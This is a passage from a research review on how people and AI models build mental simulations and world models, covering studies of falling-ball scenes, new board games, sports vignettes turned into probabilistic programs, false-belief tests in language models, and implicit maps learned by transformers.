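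Two control experiments, each with 100 people, make it less likely that people simply remember whatever their eyes passed over. In one, some obstacles were only painted on the background, so the ball would fall through them. People remembered these less well than solid obstacles in the same places, at least when the obstacle lay early in the ball's path. The other experiment used teleporters, which move the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit leaves a scene looking almost the same but sends the ball a different way. People recalled obstacles in the ball's path 69% of the time, and did no better than chance on the others. However, the falling-ball scenes don't support the model's assumption that people gradually drop obstacles they no longer need, because the best-fitting value for forgetting was zero.

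Critics of mental simulation, including Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, have argued that simulating a complicated scene would take more computation and memory than people have. The just-in-time model partly answers this objection, because it predicts well while representing only a few objects. But the scenes in these experiments had at most a handful of relevant obstacles, and only the ball moved. On a busy street, where many things move at once, a person would have to keep checking far more of the scene.

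Together, the maze and ball experiments give strong evidence that people leave out much of what they can see, but much weaker evidence that they choose the best things to leave out.

### Judging and playing new board games

In games, a player also has to imagine an opponent's moves. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for 121 games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games are all variants of tic-tac-toe. Players take turns placing pieces on a grid and usually try to get a certain number in a row. Boards range from a strip of five squares to an endless grid. In some games diagonals don't count, or the second player needs a shorter row, or whoever completes a row loses.

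First, 238 people judged games without playing them. Each person read the rules of ten games, plus ordinary tic-tac-toe, and had to think about each for at least a minute. They could try out moves on an empty board if they liked. They then estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. Together the answers give the first player's expected payoff:

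payoff = (1 − P(draw)) × [P(first player wins | no draw) − P(second player wins | no draw)].

The expected outcome of a game is scored from −1, when the second player is certain to win, to 1, when the first player is certain to win. People gave a score close to 1 to a game that requires two in a row on a five-by-five board, where the first player can win with their second piece. They gave a score close to 0 to a game that requires ten in a row on a ten-by-ten board, because they expected a draw.

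Collins and colleagues explain such judgments with a model called the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. It gives each empty square the value

2^a + 2^b + 2^c,

where a is the length of the row that the move would make, b is the length of the opponent's row that it would prevent, and c is the square's closeness to the centre, from 0 to 1. The model takes half a point off b in most cases, because people tend to care more about their own rows, and adds a point to a for a winning move. Suppose four in a row wins. Making a row of three is then worth 8, and preventing the opponent's row of three is worth about 5.7. A winning move is worth 32, and blocking the opponent's win is worth 16. The simulated player usually picks a square with a high value, but not always the highest. To judge a whole game, the model plays it six times against itself and counts the results.

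The researchers compared this with three other simulated players. The Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead and evaluates the whole board. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of planning used in the Go program AlphaGo, explores many thousands of continuations. The third moves at random. In the table, R² is the share of variation between games that a player's results account for. The last column covers 78 games for which the researchers could work out or estimate the result of perfect play.

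| Simulated player | Positions examined per move | Match with people's judgments (R²) | Match with perfect play (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Expert Gamer | 31,418 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 523,297 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

One half of the participants predicted the other half's judgments with an R² of 0.82, which left the Intuitive Gamer little room to match people better. More searching made the judgments more accurate but less like people's. The tree search's accuracy is slightly overstated because some of the "perfect play" results come from the tree search itself. People's match with perfect play was 0.62, so they were often wrong, and in much the same way as a player who looks only one move ahead. These shared mistakes are stronger evidence that people reason like the Intuitive Gamer than a good fit on games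 that everyone judges correctly.

The Expert Gamer looks further ahead than the Intuitive Gamer and also evaluates positions differently. To separate the effects of these differences, Collins and colleagues tested a version of the Intuitive Gamer that keeps the simple scoring but looks three moves ahead. It fitted people's judgments slightly less well than the one-move version, which suggests that how far ahead the model looks matters too.

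The figure of six imagined games comes from how much people's estimates varied. If everyone imagined hundreds of games, their estimates would be nearly identical, and if everyone imagined just one, the estimates would vary widely. Assuming five to seven games per person reproduced the actual spread best. If people stop some games before the end, the best figure may be closer to four. An earlier version of the study, *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), predicted people's judgments well with 20 games, most of them cut short. People probably imagine a few games, but the exact number depends on assumptions about how they do it.

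Another 246 people rated how much fun each game would be. Their favourite was a five-by-five game in which three in a row loses. From the same imagined games, the researchers extracted how balanced each game was, how long it lasted and how much better a thinking player did than a random one. These three features explained the ratings quite well, with an R² of 0.57 out of a possible 0.60. This resembles one sign of a situation model, which is that it can answer a question it wasn't built for. But the researchers chose the features and fitted their weights to the ratings, so this result is weaker evidence than the match with payoffs.

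### First moves and other people's moves

Collins and colleagues also tested whether people look further ahead when they have something to win than when they judge a game from outside. They paired 302 people to play for small bonuses, and each person played five new games and tic-tac-toe once each. The researchers then calculated the probability that each model gave to each of the 9,892 moves people made. The Intuitive Gamer typically gave a move about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that random play did. It explained people's moves best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. Its preference for the centre improved its predictions, probably because that preference matters most in the opening.

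A new group of 314 people watched recordings of these matches, which stopped at an early, a middle and a late point. At each stop, the viewers distributed five clicks over the squares where they thought the player should move. Across 249 positions, the Intuitive Gamer's predictions were closest to the viewers' answers, and the Expert Gamer's were further away than random play. The Expert Gamer often assigned nearly all the probability to a few strong moves that beginners don't see. When it evaluated a position as lost against perfect play, it rated many moves about equally, while the viewers still had a favourite.

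The model predicted moves poorly in games where completing a row loses. It also did less well on tic-tac-toe, where few people are beginners. Towards the end of a match, the version that looks three moves ahead did about as well as the one-move version, perhaps because looking ahead is easier with fewer squares left. The model's predictions about whether a game would end in a draw were also far more certain than people's. This difference doesn't show up in the payoffs, where the model matched people well, because a payoff near 0 can mean either a certain draw or an evenly matched game. Letting imagined games stop early and counting them as draws brought the model closer to people's answers.

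The Intuitive Gamer's poor fit on games where completing a row loses is probably the most informative of these failures. A player who builds a model from the rules should handle a reversed goal about as easily as a larger board. The poor fit alone doesn't show whether people handle the reversal in a way the Intuitive Gamer doesn't capture, or struggle with it, perhaps because they rely on habits from tic-tac-toe more than the theory suggests.

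Collins and colleagues also asked several language models to judge the games. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came closer to people's payoff judgments than the others did. But the researchers couldn't tell what kind of simulation, if any, it was running.

### When nobody has laid out the options

In all these experiments, the researchers give participants the details that might matter. The results can show which of these details people keep and roughly how far ahead they look, but not how people find a relevant fact in memory, as the newcomer at the boat race has to.

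The board games come closest, since their rules don't mention blocking or the value of the centre, but the researchers supplied these ideas themselves. Collins and colleagues drew them from earlier studies of similar games and from their own experience as players, and report that this combination was essentially the first they thought of. Most participants already knew tic-tac-toe and could have got the same ideas from it. The study therefore shows how people use a few sensible ideas in a new game of a familiar kind, but not where they would get such ideas in an unfamiliar kind of game. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own tasks, where the instructions specify which object to follow. They cite earlier work in which people failed to notice relevant moving objects that nobody had pointed out.

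Experience must be part of the answer. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, point to follow-up studies in which learned habits and the way people spread their attention over space influenced their construals. They give the example of ice on the road, which a driver from North Dakota has learned to look out for and a driver from southern California may overlook. They add such habits to the construal theory as a second term:

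P(C) ∝ e^(VOR(C) + H(C)).

P(C) is the probability that a driver adopts construal C, VOR is the construal's value, as before, and H is the pull of habit towards or away from the things in it.

The researchers then tested whether an observer could infer these habits from driving alone, using 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 drives by each. The observer recovered a habit of ignoring traffic cones fairly well, but had more trouble with a habit of ignoring parked cars. The simulation penalizes hitting a parked car so heavily that drivers usually take parked cars into account despite the habit, so the habit has little effect on their driving. If people are similar, an observer could watch someone drive safely for a long time without learning what they habitually overlook. The simulated drivers still choose what to consider from a list of cones, cars and patches of ice that the researchers wrote.

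## People and language models judging the same unfamiliar sports events

In their "Model Olympics" study, Wong and colleagues gave up some control over the options by letting participants write some of the details themselves. Participants read short stories about sports tournaments and judged the athletes. The researchers gave the same stories to a language model and to a version of the Model Synthesis Architecture in which that language model writes a small program for each story. If people build a situation model of each tournament, their answers should be closer to the programs' answers than to the language model's own.

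### A tournament and eight questions

Each vignette describes a sport and lists some results. One has three tug-of-war matches. Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey, Peyton and Blake lose to Avery and Casey, and Peyton and Casey lose to Avery and Blake. Peyton loses with every partner, while the others lose only when paired with Peyton. The obvious conclusion is that Peyton is weak, but a reader has to combine all three matches to reach it.

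Three of the eight questions ask where Peyton, Avery and Blake would rank in strength among 100 random athletes. Three more ask how much effort each put into the second match, from 0 to 100%. The last two ask who would win two new matches, and by how much. One match pits Peyton and Avery against Blake and Gale. Gale hasn't competed yet, so the reader also needs some idea of what an average athlete is like.

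The answers should also fit together. Someone who thinks Peyton barely tried in the second match has less reason to call Peyton weak, but the two other defeats are still some evidence of weakness.

People gave five answers to each question by clicking on a slider. Clicks close together meant they were fairly sure. Three clicks near 20 and two near 80 meant they thought the athlete was either weak or strong, and probably weak. They had to study each vignette for 15 seconds before answering, and then typically took two to three minutes.

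The tug-of-war vignettes largely copy earlier experiments. Canoe racing involves the same causes, lasting strength and changeable effort, but those experiments didn't use it. The biathlon combines skiing with shooting, with shooting accuracy in place of effort. For all three sports, the researchers drew on 16 patterns of results. In some patterns, two athletes always compete together, so the results can't show which is stronger. In others, an athlete who usually wins has one unexpected loss, and the reader has to decide whether it was just a bad day.

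### Taking the background away

The study had three experiments, and each gave readers more to work out for themselves.

| Experiment | What readers learned about the sport | Vignettes | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full background | How strength and effort vary, and how they combine to decide a match | 18 | 78 |
| Partial background | That strength, effort and other factors matter | 18 | 80 |
| Commentary | The partial background, plus one new detail from another participant | 9 | 20 |

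The full background for tug-of-war, for example, states that most athletes have average strength, that a few are much weaker or stronger, and that a team's pull is the total of its members' pulls. Readers of the partial background had to supply all this themselves. Their answers were still close to those of people who read the full version, so they probably made similar assumptions. The agreement was weaker for canoe racing, perhaps because people had their own ideas about what makes a canoe fast.

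For the commentary experiment, 20 people first acted as sports commentators. Each judged some tournaments and then wrote a detail that would make a particular future result more or less likely. For example, one athlete had pulled a muscle, another had just had an energy drink, and a third had hardly slept. The researchers collected 81 comments and showed nine of them to 20 new judges.

This experiment was less open than it sounds, because the researchers kept only comments about a single athlete and dropped general ones, such as that it was raining. Comments about rain would have been harder to judge, because a reader would have to work out whether rain favoured anybody. The judges also did not have to search for the relevant fact among irrelevant ones, since the commentators had written each detail to change a forecast. They still had to work out how the detail mattered, such as how much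 a bad shoulder weakens someone's pull and for how long.

### From a pulled shoulder to a program

The pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, to build each program. One comment concerns Kay, who beat Avery in the first match but strained a shoulder muscle, which weakened Kay's pull from then on.

The language model first translates every result, comment and question into a line of code. The comment about Kay becomes the condition that Kay both pulled a shoulder muscle and beat Avery in match 1. At this stage the code names these events but does not define them. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, had already used language models to turn sentences into probabilistic programs, but there the text stated everything the program needed.

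Next, the language model writes down relevant background knowledge in ordinary English. For Kay, it wrote that such injuries are rare, that they affect later matches, and that an injured athlete pulls less hard. It also lists what depends on what. Kay's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury, the team's pull depends on its members' pulls, and the stronger pull wins. The language model produces eight versions of this background, scores them itself, and passes on the best one. It finds most of the relevant information in this step.

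The language model then turns the background into a probabilistic program. In simplified form, the line about Kay's pull is

pull = strength × effort × injury,

where effort is a fraction, and injury is 0.7 after a pulled muscle and 1 otherwise. The program gives each athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match. For the comment about the energy drink, the language model wrote a similar line that multiplies the athlete's pull by 1.3. All these numbers are the language model's guesses.

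Finally, the computer runs the program by rejection sampling. It makes up a whole tournament by drawing strengths, efforts and injuries at random and working out who wins, then discards the tournament if it contradicts the vignette. It repeats this until it has 500 tournaments that fit. Kay's strengths in those 500 tournaments show how strong Kay probably is, and the computer forecasts a new match by simulating it in each one. All eight answers come from the same tournaments, so they are consistent with one another.

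The method is slow when the vignette contains something unusual. Kay is injured in match 1 in only one of every 20 made-up tournaments, and beats Avery in perhaps half of those. Finding 500 tournaments that fit both facts would take about 20,000 attempts, and many more if the other results have to match too.

A made-up example shows how the injury should affect the other judgments. If Kay's strength is 60 and effort is 80%, a healthy Kay pulls with a force of 48 and an injured Kay with 33.6. Suppose the injured Kay loses to someone who pulls with a force of 40. The injury is enough to explain the defeat, so the defeat is weak evidence about Kay's underlying strength, but the injury is a good reason to expect Kay to lose the next match as well. A reader who only associated injuries with doing badly might lower both their estimate of Kay's strength and their expectations for the next match.

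Small mistakes in a program can be hard to notice from its answers. The published code for Kay checks for injuries using a function with "inclusive" in its name, which suggests that it counts the current match as well as earlier ones. If so, the program weakens Kay in the first match too, which makes the win over Avery look more impressive than the commentator meant. The program would then overestimate Kay's strength, but its eight answers would still be coherent.

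Another comment describes Quinn, a newcomer who has spent far less time on the water than the other canoeists. The language model's code defined an inexperienced canoeist as one whose strength and effort are both below certain levels, so learning that Quinn is new to canoeing implies that Quinn is weak and isn't trying. A better program would have added skill as another cause of speed, so that Quinn's inexperience didn't affect the estimate of Quinn's strength. Wong and colleagues report that the pipeline was often good at rearranging the parts in its example programs but had trouble creating new ones, and Quinn's program seems to be an example of this.

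### How closely each system matched people

The researchers ran the pipeline ten times on each vignette, with a new program each time, to stand in for ten participants. They compared the pipeline with Llama 3.1 70B answering the questions directly, and with the same model writing out its reasoning first. In the two experiments without commentary, they also compared it with programs they had written by hand for each sport. They couldn't do this in the commentary experiment because the hand-written programs have no variables for injuries or energy drinks.

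They measured how closely a system's answers matched people's in two ways. The first is R², calculated from the average answer to each question. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better. If half of people's answers are at 20 and half are at 80, a system that always answers 50 gets the average exactly right but has a Wasserstein distance of 30.

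The researchers estimated how good a match could be by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves and comparing the halves' answers. The pipeline's R² with people was generally within the range found between the halves, and its spread of answers was about as close to people's as the two halves' spreads were to each other. Llama 3.1 70B matched people less well overall than the pipeline did, and writing out its reasoning didn't remove the gap. The hand-written programs were also generally closer to people than Llama was.

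However, this standard is not very demanding. People's answers were noisy, so the range for the two halves was wide, and in the commentary experiment each half contained only ten people. A model could match people as well as another small group does and still miss much of what they have in common.

The gap between the language model and the people was bigger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although strength and effort work in nearly the same way in both sports. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model did better at tug-of-war because it had been trained on published problems of that kind. This explanation is reasonable, and the difference between the sports is what one would expect if the model was partly reusing answers.

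For the biathlon, though, the language model matched people about as well as the programs did. This fits poorly with the idea that language models do worse as situations become less familiar, because the researchers had included the biathlon as the most novel of the three sports. They point out that participants said they didn't know the sport, whereas the language model probably had information about it. The pipeline gets its information from the same language model, so both systems may have differed from people in the same way. If so, a system may sometimes match people poorly only because it has more information than they do. In the summary of a later version of the study, Wong and colleagues report that the pipeline beat the language model in all experiments, but this describes whole experiments and so doesn't show the exception for the biathlon.

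### Why the comments widened the gap

The pipeline's advantage was greatest in the commentary experiment. Wong and colleagues think language models are fairly good at recalling a relevant fact, such as that injuries weaken people, but worse at combining it with everything else in the story. The pipeline needs the language model only to recall such facts and write them into a program. Running the program then combines the injury with the results.

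Besides adding comments, the commentary experiment used easier patterns of results, including matches between single athletes, and slightly different questions. It also left out the biathlon, the one sport in which the language model had kept up, and that alone would make the average gap look bigger. These differences make it hard to say how much of the wider gap the new details caused. A cleaner test would present the same tournament with and without a comment and measure how much the comment changes people's answers and each system's.

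### Overreacting to an upset

Some of the language model's worst answers came after a surprising result. In one canoe-racing vignette, athlete A is often on teams that beat C's, but loses to C once, in the fourth race. People judged C to be well below average. The language model judged C to be particularly strong and expected C's team to beat A's next time, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. In a biathlon vignette, Q and L beat N's team four times out of five, but the language model still leaned towards judging Q and L weak and expecting N to win.

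After a run of wins, one upset should only slightly lower the probability that the winning team is stronger. Suppose the stronger of two teams wins 75% of the time, and either team is equally likely to be the stronger one. After one team wins four races in a row, the odds that it is stronger are 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. A defeat in the fifth race divides the odds by three, to 27 to 1, and the probability is still 96%. A reader can also attribute the defeat to a lack of effort that day, which is why the vignettes with upsets include a question about effort in the match with the unexpected result. The programs account for this possibility automatically.

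Wong and colleagues call this analysis tentative. They noticed the pattern by looking through the answers and haven't reported how often it occurs. They consider two explanations. One is that nothing forces the language model's answers to be consistent, so an upset can change one judgment without the other results limiting the change. The other is that the model may be responding to the wording of the story, in which an upset stands out, rather than to its causes. Moving the upset to a different place in the list, or describing it less strikingly, would help distinguish them. Revealing the results one at a time, as happens in life, would also be useful, because the study gave people and models all of them at once.

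People's answers tend to cluster around a few values, which are usually sensible, and none of the systems reproduces this pattern. The programs' answers are smoother and less certain. The language model's answers also cluster, but often around the wrong values.

### How much the worked examples contributed

In the experiments without comments, the pipeline's prompts included four worked examples with complete programs, covering the other two sports, a diving event and an exam. When the language model wrote a program for canoe racing, it therefore had an example for tug-of-war, where the causes are almost the same. When it answered the questions itself, its prompt contained only the vignette and the instructions that participants saw. Some of the pipeline's advantage may therefore come from the examples rather than from running a program. Researchers could test this by giving the language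 model the same examples and the finished program, and asking it to answer without running anything.

The examples seem to have mattered a lot. Moving from the full background to the partial one hardly changed the pipeline's judgments of strength or its forecasts, with an R² of at least 0.95 between the two sets of answers in every sport. For effort and shooting accuracy, the R² was lower, between 0.76 and 0.92. People's answers changed more than the pipeline's. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's programs are not varied enough and that the examples influence them too strongly. If so, the partial-background experiment is a weaker test of finding relevant knowledge than it appears, because much of the missing background was in the examples.

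At first, the pipeline's programs also often failed to capture that a pulled shoulder matters only in later matches. The pipeline could handle comments like this about timing once the researchers gave it a set of functions for time relations such as before and after, with an example of how to use them. But they added these functions because they had seen it fail, so its later success doesn't show how it would handle other concepts it has no functions for.

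The comparison is also dated, because Llama 3.1 70B is not a reasoning model and far stronger language models now exist. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better on these vignettes, but also to write better programs inside the pipeline, and they do not predict which effect would be larger. In the board-game study, the early reasoning model o1 matched people's judgments of payoffs better than the other language models did, so the gap may well have narrowed. A stronger model might also match people less well because it is more accurate than they are. The study therefore shows little about the limits of language models in general, beyond what one 2024 model did with these stories.

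### Whether people run anything like these programs

The pipeline shows that building a small probabilistic model and reasoning inside it is enough to produce roughly human answers, but not that people reason this way. The hand-written and automatically written programs differ in their details yet fit people's answers about equally well, and some quite different process might fit them too.

The researchers pooled every participant's clicks, which adds to the doubt. If five people are sure an athlete is strong and five are sure the athlete is weak, their pooled answers look just like those of ten people who can't decide, and a program that calculates an even chance of each would match both groups. The match in spread therefore doesn't show that any one person has the uncertainty that the program calculates.

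Neither measure checks coherence directly. The researchers chose the eight questions so that the answers would bear on one another, but R² and the Wasserstein distance both treat each question separately. Someone could rank Peyton last and still expect Peyton to win, and the pooled figures might not show it. The study already has the data for a better test, which would check whether each person's eight answers could come from one model. LeGris and colleagues' method of searching for a program that reproduces a particular wrong answer could be adapted for this. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest matching programs to individual participants and asking people what they are thinking about.

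People don't imagine 20,000 tournaments in two minutes. If they imagine only a handful, as the board-game experiments suggest they do with games, their answers would bunch around a few values. This could explain why people's answers cluster more than the programs' do, although giving only five clicks might also make answers look clustered. Researchers could start to test this without a new experiment by rerunning the programs with only five or six tournaments and seeing whether the fit improves.

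### Writing programs for other people's behaviour

These programs treat an athlete's effort as a random quantity, sometimes linked to strength. They don't model athletes' reasoning, such as deciding to save energy because the next opponents look easy. But many unfamiliar situations depend on what other people are trying to do, and later systems write programs that model this.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ROTE. Given someone's actions, ROTE has a language model write many short Python programs that might produce them, then gives more weight to the programs that fit the actions better. In one example, a robot in a simulated house picks up a toy. It might be tidying the toys away in the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room. When the robot puts the toy on a chair, the programs that put toys on chairs gain most of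 the weight, and ROTE can predict what the robot will do with the next toy.

The weight of a program λ (lambda), given the history h of what the agent has seen and done, follows

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) × P(a₁ | o₁, λ) × P(a₂ | o₂, λ) × …,

where each o is something the agent observed and each a is what it did next. P(λ) is the program's weight before any evidence, and the method favours short programs. A program names one action at each step, and ROTE allows a small chance that the agent does something else. Suppose there are five possible actions, and ROTE gives the named one a probability of 90% and the others 2.5% each. Every correct prediction is then worth 36 times as much as a wrong one. After seven steps, a program that got everything right has about 1,300 times the weight of an equally short one that got two steps wrong. So a few observations can be enough.

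Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a simple grid world and in the household simulator. It was up to 50% more accurate than other methods, which included asking a language model directly for the next action. It also predicted the moves of human players in the grid world about as well as other people did. Ten hand-written routines controlled the artificial agents in the grid world, which favours ROTE somewhat because it searches for exactly this kind of routine. The results with human players and with household robots run by language models are better evidence, since no short program generated their behaviour.

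ROTE saves effort by leaving out beliefs and desires. To predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, an observer doesn't need to know where the pedestrian is going. But if the light is broken, the routine no longer helps, and the observer has to consider what the pedestrian wants and whether they have noticed that the light is broken.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) brings back beliefs and desires. It proposes that a person's general understanding of minds is like a specialised programming language, and thinking about a particular social situation is like writing a program in it. Its example is memo, a real language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". These terms can nest, so the same small language can describe what Alice thinks Bob wants or what Bob thinks Alice knows.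 In the terms used for the boat race, the language corresponds to a world model and each program to a situation model.

This proposal suggests a way to understand the pipeline's trouble with time. Chandra and colleagues point out that a library of functions written for one subject works as a small language. When the Model Olympics researchers supplied functions for before and after, they were in effect extending the language the pipeline could use to write programs. In Chandra and colleagues' account, a three-year-old who can't yet represent a false belief similarly has a language that can't express one, and part of growing up is changing that language. Several laboratories already use memo to model social reasoning, but that doesn't show that people think in anything like it.

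## Text-based tests of whether language models track situations and underlying rules

Three-year-olds who can't yet represent a false belief can still say where a toy is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* examines whether language models can likewise track a situation without representing a character's false belief about it, using only the probabilities the models give to the next word.

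In one of its stories, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the story ends with the unfinished sentence "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that keeps track of what David saw should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In a matching story, David watches Marta move the wine, so the answer is "fridge". Other versions end with David going to get the wine, which tests the same thing without mentioning his thoughts.

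The researchers also asked where the object was at the start and end of each story, and who had put it in each place. Answering these questions requires keeping track of events but not understanding anyone's beliefs.

### Facts before beliefs

Olmo2 and Pythia are families of open models whose developers have published copies saved at many points in pretraining, so researchers can see roughly when an ability appears. The study tested three Olmo2 models, the largest of which has 13 billion weights and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. The largest Pythia model is nearly as big but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

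The Pythia models stayed around chance on the belief questions at every size. The smallest Olmo2 model didn't learn to answer them either, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, and only late in pretraining, so the ability seems to need both a large model and a lot of text. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved earlier on location questions than on belief questions, and reached higher accuracy on the location questions. This order fits the idea that tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts, but doesn't prove it.

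The belief answers depended heavily on the verb. The table shows how often the 13-billion model favoured the old location, averaged over pretraining.

| End of the story | David was away (old location is right) | David watched (old location is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks…" | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| "David goes to get…" | 29.5% | 21.9% |

Changing the verb moved the answers by 28 to 38 percentage points, while changing what David had seen moved them by only 8 to 18. These averages include copies of the model saved early in training, which had learned very little. By the end of the main training stage, the model was slightly above chance even when David had been away and the story didn't mention his thoughts. Later training on instructions improved this further but didn't remove the effect of "thinks". People often say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it is false, so a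 model that has learned this pattern will often get David's false belief right without working out what he saw.

In the stories that ended with Marta's name, the model favoured the garage after "Marta thinks", even though Marta moved the wine and so knows where it is. It was also more likely to favour the garage when David had a false belief. The researchers estimated that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong location by about nine, and David's false belief multiplied them by about two and a half.

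The model usually identified who had moved the object to its final place. When asked who had put it in its first place, it tended to name the same person, even when the researchers made the two questions almost identical. It tracked the locations correctly but confused the people, and working out what David believes requires knowing who did what. None of these models wrote out any reasoning, and all are much weaker than current ones, so the study is better evidence of how such abilities develop than of their limits.

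### Valid moves from an incoherent map

A system can get nearly every next step right without tracking anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

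Two positions may allow the same next move and differ only in the moves they allow much later, so Vafa and colleagues used two tests that compare longer continuations. They trained networks on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

The first measure compares two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same directions are possible after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The compression score is roughly the share of such pairs for which the network does so.

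The second test takes pairs of routes that end in different places, where some directions work after the first route but not after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these directions that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of all directions the network treats this way that actually work only after the first route.

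The researchers also added detours. At each turn, there was some chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random valid turn, and the network had to find its way from there.

| Routes used in training | Valid next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid trips with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
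| Shortest routes in varying traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, because it often couldn't recover after leaving its original route.

The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wandering. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They then inserted errors into correct routes at the rate the network made them, and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the result can't be explained by a network that has an accurate map and makes occasional errors. Yet the same network handled most detours and still completed 74%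 of trips when three in four turns were random, which shows that an incoherent map can be enough for a lot of driving.

The scores depend partly on a threshold the researchers chose. A network gives almost every continuation some probability, so they had to decide how much counts as accepting it. They used 1% at each step in their main results and also tried other values. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids the need for such a threshold by testing networks with adversarial sequences, which are chosen to make the networks fail.

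Vafa and colleagues also tested eight off-the-shelf language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which clues could come next. Its compression score was only 0.21, and scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The result shows that solving fully specified puzzles is a weak test of whether a model consistently tracks the possible arrangements as clues are added. It is weak evidence about current models, since those tested date from 2023 and 2024.

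### What a network assumes when it meets new data

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a network generalises after further training on a small new dataset. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of these rules over others. A network that has learned how planets move should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

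The researchers gave each position in the board game Othello a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a network on 100 labelled examples and checked its guesses for other sequences of moves. The guesses should agree when two sequences lead to the same board and often differ when they lead to different boards. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored each property from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect performance).

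A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. An identical network with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the earlier training hadn't helped.

This may be because predicting legal moves doesn't require tracking the whole board. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks were more likely to confuse such boards. When the researchers trained a network to report the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

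However, the earlier training helped with more natural questions. When trained to say which colour had more pieces on the board, the transformer that had already learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that started from scratch. It must have learned something useful about the board that did not show up in the test with random labels.

The best-known result concerns orbits. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law explains them by the force between a planet and its sun,

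F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network's assumptions resembled Newton's, the researchers trained it further to predict this force. They then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the data were good enough.

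In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from growing. They could then read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity when it could use 100 past positions, and the gravitational force just as well when it could use only the last two.

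The first of these networks also predicted orbits more accurately. So a network that hasn't found Newton's law may still have a model of the orbit, closer to Kepler's, that suits its training task better. But researchers can sometimes read a quantity from a network that doesn't use that quantity, so these results don't show that either network would do well on Vafa's test.

Nearly all of these networks were small and trained on a single kind of data. Their results show that predicting the next step well doesn't guarantee a coherent model of what produces it, but not what a general language model has learned from physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces without being told what the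 numbers were. Most of the answers were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made mistakes in calculating so many values.

### Altered alphabets, then and now

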